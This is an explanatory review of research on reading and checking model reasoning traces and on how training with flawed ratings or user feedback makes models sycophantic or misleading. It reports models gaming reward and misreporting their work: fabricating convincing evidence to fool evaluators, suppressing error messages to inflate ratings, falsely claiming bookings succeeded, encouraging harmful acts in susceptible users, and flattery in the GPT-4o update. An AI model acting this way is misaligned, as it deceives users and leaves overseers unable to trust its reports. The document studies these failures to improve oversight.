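Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. This doesn't establish their conclusion that developers can't keep traces readable without losing performance, because their measure of drift covers the final answer as well as the trace. A model that gave almost no probability to the wrong answers people sometimes write would count as having drifted far, even if its traces read like a person's. DeepSeek found better evidence of a trade-off. Its R1-Zero model switched between English and Chinese in its traces, and penalising the switching made traces more readable but lowered performance.

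### What drifted traces look like

One participant in an online discussion, *The unintelligibility is ours*, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a GPT-5 trace that came to light when METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5. The trace contains the line "Ear illusions" shortly before an ordinary phrase introducing the last steps of some code. The participant who quoted o3 doubts that such language is an efficient private shorthand, because an efficient code would have little reason to repeat a word.

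It is hard to say how common such text is. Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning traces, also called chains of thought (CoTs), before returning to clear prose in their final answers. But many companies host R1, an open model, and *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the experiment with a different host. GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility both times. In the original data, 20% of R1's traces scored 7 or higher, while none in the rerun scored above 5. R1 also answered more questions correctly in the rerun, which suggests that the first host had set it up badly.

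Jose accepted that faulty set-ups had contaminated the results. Some published gibberish may therefore come from running a model incorrectly rather than from its training. This is unlikely to explain the o3 and GPT-5 examples, because OpenAI has not released those models for download.

### Can readers follow a trace?

Whether a reader can follow a trace depends on its wording and its completeness. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score these separately, each from 0 to 4, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. Coverage is whether the trace contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. A trace that only states the answer is perfectly legible but has almost no coverage.

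Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate four types of reasoning trace for questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. The first type was R1's raw traces. GPT-4o-mini turned these into the second and third types, which were short summaries and explanations of the answer. A program produced the fourth by extracting the relevant facts from the passage. Each participant read five examples of one type, with 25 participants per type. The table gives some of their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

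| Measure | Raw R1 | Summary | Explanation | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Although readers often like ordinary model prose, these participants rated the raw traces lowest on every measure of interpretability and found them the most demanding to read. The researchers had earlier fine-tuned four small models on each type of trace. Training on R1's raw traces nevertheless gave the highest accuracy in three of the four, while the program's traces, which people rated clearest, did worse than the summaries and explanations.

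The groups were small, and all worked on one kind of question. Length may explain much of the difference, since R1's traces are often long and the summaries were meant to stay under 100 words. A rating of 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, so participants found the raw traces more tiring than incomprehensible. Most importantly, participants rated how clear the text seemed, and nobody tested whether they had understood it.

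### Measuring legibility without a human reader

Other researchers measure a trace's legibility by whether a weaker model can use it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut each trace off at several points and checked whether a small model could reach the right answer from the part it was given. They call the small model's average accuracy across the cut-off points transfer utility. The score is higher when the small model can use the trace early on, so a trace that skips steps only a stronger model can fill in scores badly.

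They applied the measure to about 84,000 traces from 12 open models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for transfer utility. More accurate models tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, was among the most accurate and ranked first. R1 ranked third, so its traces can be useful to a weaker model even though Bhambri and colleagues' participants found them a chore to read.

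In maths, transfer utility also correlated with how well small models could detect wrong traces. On graduate-level science questions, the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the necessary knowledge. Roytburg and colleagues caution that legibility for people may differ. People can get bored reading a trace of 4,000 word fragments. Small models may also share language patterns with the model that wrote the trace.

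### Can readers find the errors?

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an early OpenAI study, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school maths and rewarded only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the model still got the answers right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training.

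The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model called the verifier. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when told to be helpful and with wrong ones when told to be sneaky. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the latest solutions of both kinds, which made the verifier harder to fool.

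By the end of training, the helpful prover had become much better at maths, and contractors could check its solutions just as well as those from before training. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at about 60% compared with 80%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The 45-second limit makes this a test of quick checking, and people with more time might have judged the long solutions more accurately. The evidence on solutions designed to fool people is also less certain. Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may have been flawed.

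Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trained only for correctness finds the answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Training rewards the translator for keeping the solver's answer but not for preserving the reasoning behind it, so a reader could use a good translation to check the answer without learning how the solver found it.

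### Newer tests with people

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge R1's answers to problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants could not easily check the answers themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the researchers' other results.

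| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Explanation for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Explanations for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results are less negative than their conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. Seeing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about two, so participants' overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%. But the trace didn't help them catch errors, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Participants accepted the smallest share of wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, as in Si and colleagues' earlier experiment with ChatGPT. Each group made only about 100 judgments of each kind, so most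 of these differences could be due to chance.

People may also prefer layouts that make errors harder to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) had 50 participants read GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some with a single planted error. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also reported errors in correct reasoning more often, and they trusted these formats but showed little willingness to check them.

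GPT-5 wrote this reasoning in response to prompts that asked for a particular format. The reasoning averaged fewer than four steps, while a raw trace can have hundreds of steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explanations written for users than about raw traces, where errors are probably harder to find.

In the experiments in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect. Participants who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who read flawless reasoning, so a reader's trust is no sign that the reasoning is sound. Omissions are even harder to judge in a compressed trace, because the reader has to decide whether a missing step is an error or something the model left unstated.

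### Can readers tell what drove the answer?

Even a trace that is easy to follow can mislead people about how the model used it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with traces from R1 and Qwen3 on grade-school maths, which the 80 participants, all graduates, could easily understand. To find what caused a given sentence in a trace, the researchers removed one earlier sentence and had the model write the given sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as a cause. Participants had to pick the cause from four candidates.

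Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a clear difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

One question shows why the task was so hard. A trace about a man running sprints includes the statement "Each sprint is 60 meters". This statement changed when the researchers removed a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model began by considering what to find first. A reader would naturally trace the statement to the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the distance was also in the original question, so the model could still use it after the researchers removed that sentence.

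The test therefore partly measures how well people can judge what leads a model to write one sentence rather than another. Participants could misjudge that and still understand the mathematical argument. The low scores are strong evidence against reading a trace as a record of cause and effect, but weaker evidence that people misunderstand its content.

### Judged and actual importance

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's effect on the final answer instead of the next sentence. They had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original trace:

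importance = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step)

In the model's reasoning on one geometry problem, two steps both began by raising a possible mistake, and a reader could not have told from their wording which one mattered. The first left the chance of reaching the same answer unchanged. The second identified a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

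A step counted as consequential if the researchers could be confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of steps met this threshold in the main test, which used maths solutions by a small Qwen3 model. The judges were language models, not people. Some rated each step from the text, while others, called critics, had first trained on measured examples.

The untrained judges did poorly. The critics did much better, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics ranked as most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge would have scored only about 60% on solutions with wrong answers and 72% on those with right answers.

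Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for this gap. In wrong solutions, the consequential step is often the one that gives the final answer, which is easy to recognise. An obvious mistake may also be easier to spot than the step that makes a correct solution work. People might do better than these critics, but they would see the same text and would usually lack the critics' training on measured examples.

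On this measure, a step has low importance if the model was about as likely to reach the same answer before writing the step as after. A calculation can be essential to a solution and still have an importance of zero, if the model would almost always have made it anyway. So a step with low importance may still be correct and necessary.

Sometimes no step in a trace is consequential. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 personal disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. With an ordinary prompt, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. In most of these cases the verdict was in effect fixed before the reasoning began, so even a careful reader could mistake the argument in the trace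 for the cause of the verdict.

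## What happens when a model is trained on these judgments?

A rater who accepts a wrong answer misjudges only one text, but training on that rating can lead the model to give similar wrong answers to any user, because training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between true quality, the human rating and the reward model's score. Establishing true quality may take several people with no time limit, whereas a human rating usually takes one person a few minutes. The reward model imitates that rating, and its score takes little enough computation to produce for every answer in training.

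Training directly raises the score that the reward model gives. If human ratings don't rise too, people can usually see the problem. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that was rewarded with an automatic score and learned to write summaries people could barely read. A problem is much harder to notice when human ratings rise but true quality doesn't, because the model seems better to the people checking it.

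### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training on a reward makes a behaviour more common. Developers usually train for a high average reward while penalising the model for moving far from its starting version. A number called β sets the balance, and a larger β means more pressure to earn reward. If the training works perfectly, each answer's probability changes as follows:

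new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It follows that

change in how often a behaviour occurs = covariance(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / Z

where "behaviour" is 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show it have larger exponential weights, on average, than those that don't.

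Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%. The reward is 1.0 for agreement and 0.5 for correction, and β is 2. Agreement then has a weight of e², or about 7.39, and correction has a weight of e¹, or about 2.72. Multiplying these weights by the old probabilities gives 2.22 for agreement and 1.90 for correction, so the trained model agrees with the false belief in 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%, of its answers.

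With the same rewards, agreement would reach 41% if β were 1 and 76% if β were 4. A reward model would learn this gap of 0.5 if raters chose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. With enough pressure, training can therefore amplify raters' modest preference into nearly uniform behaviour. Zhang and colleagues use the same arithmetic to propose that a slight preference for familiar text makes assistants repeat themselves.

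The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief, because training amplifies answers the model already gives. If only 1% of its answers agreed, the same rewards with a β of 2 would raise that figure to 2.7%.

The average reward can be a poor guide when β is large, because exponential weights magnify rare high scores. Suppose every correction still earns 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and one in ten is unusually charming and earns 2. Agreement then earns 0.2 on average. When β is 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 28% of answers, but when β is 2 it rises to 50%. A developer who saw sycophancy fall under light training could therefore see it rise under heavier training.

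### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons in which one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the chance that raters prefer agreement into log-odds, which equal the score difference that corresponds to that chance under the Bradley–Terry model. If the average of these log-odds is positive, an ideal reward model will score agreement higher on average.

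Raters can favour the agreeing answer in most pairs even when their average log-odds of choosing it are negative, because a few pairs in which almost everyone rejects it can outweigh many in which it wins narrowly. For example, if raters choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly below zero (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09).

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On the rest, the correcting answers scored higher, so training should make the model less sycophantic.

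They checked this prediction with best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. They had sorted the prompts using a different model's answers, which makes the test more convincing. But the proofs assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which real training doesn't have.

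Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the first example, the penalty would be 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty in training.

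They also suspect that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the prompt's mistake. This would apply to arena votes and thumbs-up clicks. The preference data give the conjecture limited support, since arena voters only sometimes preferred agreement more strongly than annotators acting as users did.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

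Raters with no bias towards agreement can also mislead training if they can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem. In its main example, an AI agent has to install software, and the rater reads only a log of the results. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so an empty log could mean either that it never tried to install the program or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

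Suppose a rater gives a failed installation −5 and no attempt 0. The rater will give −5 to a log that shows the error, but −0.5 to an empty log if they think there is a 10% chance that the installation failed. Hiding the error therefore raises the rating by 4.5 points, although the computer is in the same state either way. If the rater put the chance of failure at 90%, hiding the error would raise the rating by only 0.5 points.

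Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gets a better rating by making raters overestimate its work. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent sacrifices real value to stop raters underestimating its work. For example, if a rater wouldn't trust a short log, an agent may produce a long one that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

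They prove that if training finds the behaviour with the best ratings, and that behaviour isn't truly the best available, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on a simple identity:

rated value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The best-rated behaviour has a higher rated value than the truly best behaviour, but a lower true value. This is possible only if raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the truly best behaviour. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, but it doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

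Developers could sometimes correct for this if they knew what the rater believed when they saw each log. A reward model that used this information led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But sometimes no amount of feedback is enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from the rater's choices how much the rater would mind the suppression.

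Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar problem in simulated shopping. Their assistants, built on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, advised shoppers who could not see the products' features. A larger model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations before learning how the purchases turned out. As one assistant trained on this feedback, the shopper's satisfaction rose but the true value of the purchases fell below zero, so on average the shopper would have done better to buy nothing. When the shopper learned the outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and value both rose.

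A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), counted how often the Llama-3-8B assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

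Because the three situations were equally common in the test, what the assistant knew supported about 73% of its claims that a product had the feature before training, and 39% afterwards. The researchers also estimated the assistant's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had stopped reporting what it knew, rather than become much more confused about the products. All the training feedback came from a simulated shopper, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much training on real customers' ratings would change a commercial assistant's behavior.

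### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for real people to catch. They used two tasks where they could check whether the model was right. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests each.

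The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments about similar questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how evaluators worked and found that most relied on two or three simple tests. They then rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

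For the final comparison, the researchers hired 35 freelancers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 computer science and engineering students for the programming task. All had passed a trial round. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had 10 minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training.

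| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the models were trained, although the models were hardly any more accurate. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it could answer doesn't explain the increase. When the model had been trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

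Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people didn't cause the higher averages.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one answer about the economics of academic publishing, it supported the wrong choice with made-up quotations full of statistics, which led the evaluator to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the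 mistake easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. Accuracy then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This supports their view that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### What the critics found

Researchers who had planned to build on the experiment examined its code and argued that the reading task was unrealistic. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could not check the argument against the story, so they could reward little beyond how convincing it sounded.

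The model being trained saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. So on most questions the model could only guess and make its guess sound good. In the critics' reruns of the original set-up, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

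The critics then corrected the version that used the Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, and replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which could read longer texts. They also had the new model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 50% to above 70%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly as the reward rose.

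Several things had changed at once, so another run kept the new model and instructions but again left some stories shortened or missing. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the full stories, and the decline disappeared because of the new model or the new instructions.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people found the corrected model's remaining mistakes more convincing. A model can become more accurate while its errors become harder to catch. If its accuracy rose from 50% to 72% and evaluators' false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, evaluators would accept about 20 wrong answers out of every 100 instead of 24, even though they would be more likely to miss any given mistake.

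The critics looked at the programming task less closely. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions were so long that their endings were cut off, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in this task.

### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed rewards to study what happens under flawed supervision. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving people. In their view, the reward models differ enough from human evaluators that a model misleading people still counts as unintended.

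They also defended the set-up as realistic. They left out the story to represent people who don't have time to check a long document, as in earlier research on debates between models. They said that common training software shortens texts in the same way, and that many companies may be unable to afford training on long ones.

The critics had already answered part of this defence. Judges in the earlier debate research also couldn't read the whole story, but they had other help, such as a tool that showed which quotations were genuine. The critics also complained that the paper never mentions the missing information. This complaint is slightly too harsh, since a table in the paper's appendix lists the inputs without the story. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission or disclose how severely the stories were cut.

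The reply makes a reasonable case that the deception was unintended, but it doesn't show that the training was typical. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would normally let the model read it. Here the model usually lacked the information it needed to improve, so its failure to become more accurate on the reading task is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

The human measurements are more informative. The evaluators had the story, and they still accepted many more wrong answers after training. The experiment is still good evidence that a reward computed without checking the facts can teach a model to mislead people who can check them. It is an extreme case of the problem Lang and colleagues described, since the reward model is like a rater who sees only the log. The criticism applies less to the programming result, but only 10 people evaluated the programs, and the reward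 came from two easy tests rather than human ratings.

### Training on users' reactions

Many companies also collect thumbs-up clicks and other reactions from users. These cost almost nothing to gather, but training on them risks teaching a model to tell each user what that person wants to hear, which the user's messages often reveal. Paid annotation mostly avoids this risk because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

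In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from other models playing users. In one scenario, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

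In another scenario, users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made only 2% of the users respond well to harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theorem. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, so training can make a behaviour more common with one kind of user without making it more or less common with others.

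Such targeting is hard to detect. A developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from that 2% of users (0.98⁵⁰). Williams and colleagues found that when these users made up 2% of all users in training, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training data, but it did improve the test scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

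No real people took part, and the researchers chose users' reactions that would reward bad behaviour. In most of the personal-problem experiments, the simulated users' descriptions also hinted at whether they were gullible, though the researchers report that the result held without such hints. The study shows what training can do if a few users respond this way, but it can't show how many real users do.

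*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each.

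| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The new versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the high weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished talking. Han and colleagues explain that people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had received hearts at twice the usual rate. The users had not necessarily liked the farewell itself. Their reactions could accurately reflect how they felt about the conversation, yet the reward model still learned from them to favor farewells.

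The helpfulness score is also a reward model's estimate, based on annotators' judgments, so its fall doesn't prove that the answers became less useful. But the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it could do little to prevent a decline in accuracy. The rise in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. Nearly all of the chatbot's users left no heart either way, and the absence of a heart is hard to interpret.

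### The GPT-4o update

A few months after Williams and colleagues' study, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and soon saw that the model was also validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

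The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' clicks had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Changing the weight given to users' clicks could reverse which answer training favors, even if the users and the main reward stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 higher than an answer that agrees with the user, while the reward from clicks scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. If clicks have half the weight of the main reward, the correction still leads by 0.05. If the two have equal weight, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2, and training pushes the model toward agreement.

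Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. The company released the update because of the favourable test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that decision wrong.

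The users' trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had used to train the model. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up should do well in such a trial whether or not its advice is better. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles as well as their own taste, though their warning was vague.

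OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users reacted well. It did not publish measurements of how much each change to the model had contributed to the sycophancy, so the case is clearer evidence that ratings can miss sycophancy than that thumbs-up data caused it.

### When training reduces sycophancy

Later training can also make a model less sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which share a base model and differ only in their later training. Llama 3.3 was sycophantic about a tenth as often as Llama 3.1. The researchers also trained two smaller models specifically against sycophancy, which reduced its rate from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma.

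The models' internal workings changed much less. Some components of the Llama model were involved in both sycophancy and lying, and this overlap hardly changed from one version to the next. Training may therefore have suppressed the behaviour without removing what produces it. If so, a later change to the rewards could bring it back. The comparison doesn't show what Meta changed, so the improvement could have come from better ratings, a different mix of rewards or something else in the training data.

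## What makes ratings more reliable?

Training amplifies whatever raters reward, so developers need to know how often their raters accept wrong answers. They can measure this by mixing outputs with known errors into the raters' ordinary work. They can then try to lower the rate with better working conditions or help from another model, and in some fields they can check outputs with a test or a proof instead of relying on raters to read them. Rubrics, style control and filters for inconsistent raters cost less, but they change only how developers collect or process judgments and don't help raters determine whether a statement is true.

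### Planting known errors

Suppose a developer puts an error into each of 50 answers and raters accept 18 of them. The false positive rate is 36%, but with so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 50%. If the raters accepted 72 out of 200, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 30% to 43%. The developer also has to include answers known to be correct, because raters who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

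The result can be used to correct other figures. Suppose the same raters reject 5% of the known correct answers and 15% of the model's ordinary answers. If w is the share of ordinary answers that are wrong, then

0.15 = 0.64w + 0.05(1 − w)

which makes w about 17%. With the two ends of the interval in place of 36%, w comes out at 14% or 22%.

This calculation assumes that raters miss planted errors as often as they miss the model's own. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the developer will think the raters are better than they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in scientific papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, and three of the strongest caught only 57% to 73% of the subtlest.

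Reliability also depends on the type of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People also find omissions hard to notice in a model's reasoning, so an audit that contains only false statements will probably make raters look more reliable than they are. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

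It is difficult to create errors that match those current models make. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find, and more severe on average, than a second set of bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. But the second set included only bugs that a rater had caught, so it left out the ones that raters miss.

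A developer could instead use errors that specialists find in a current model's output after a long check, although specialists miss some too. Planted errors also go out of date. Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed more errors after the model was trained on a flawed reward, so an audit using the earlier model's mistakes would have overestimated how well the evaluators caught the later model's errors.

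### Time and practice

Raters often have only a few minutes for each answer, and sometimes less than one. More time should help them find errors they are able to find, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI critics did. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews, and then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries.

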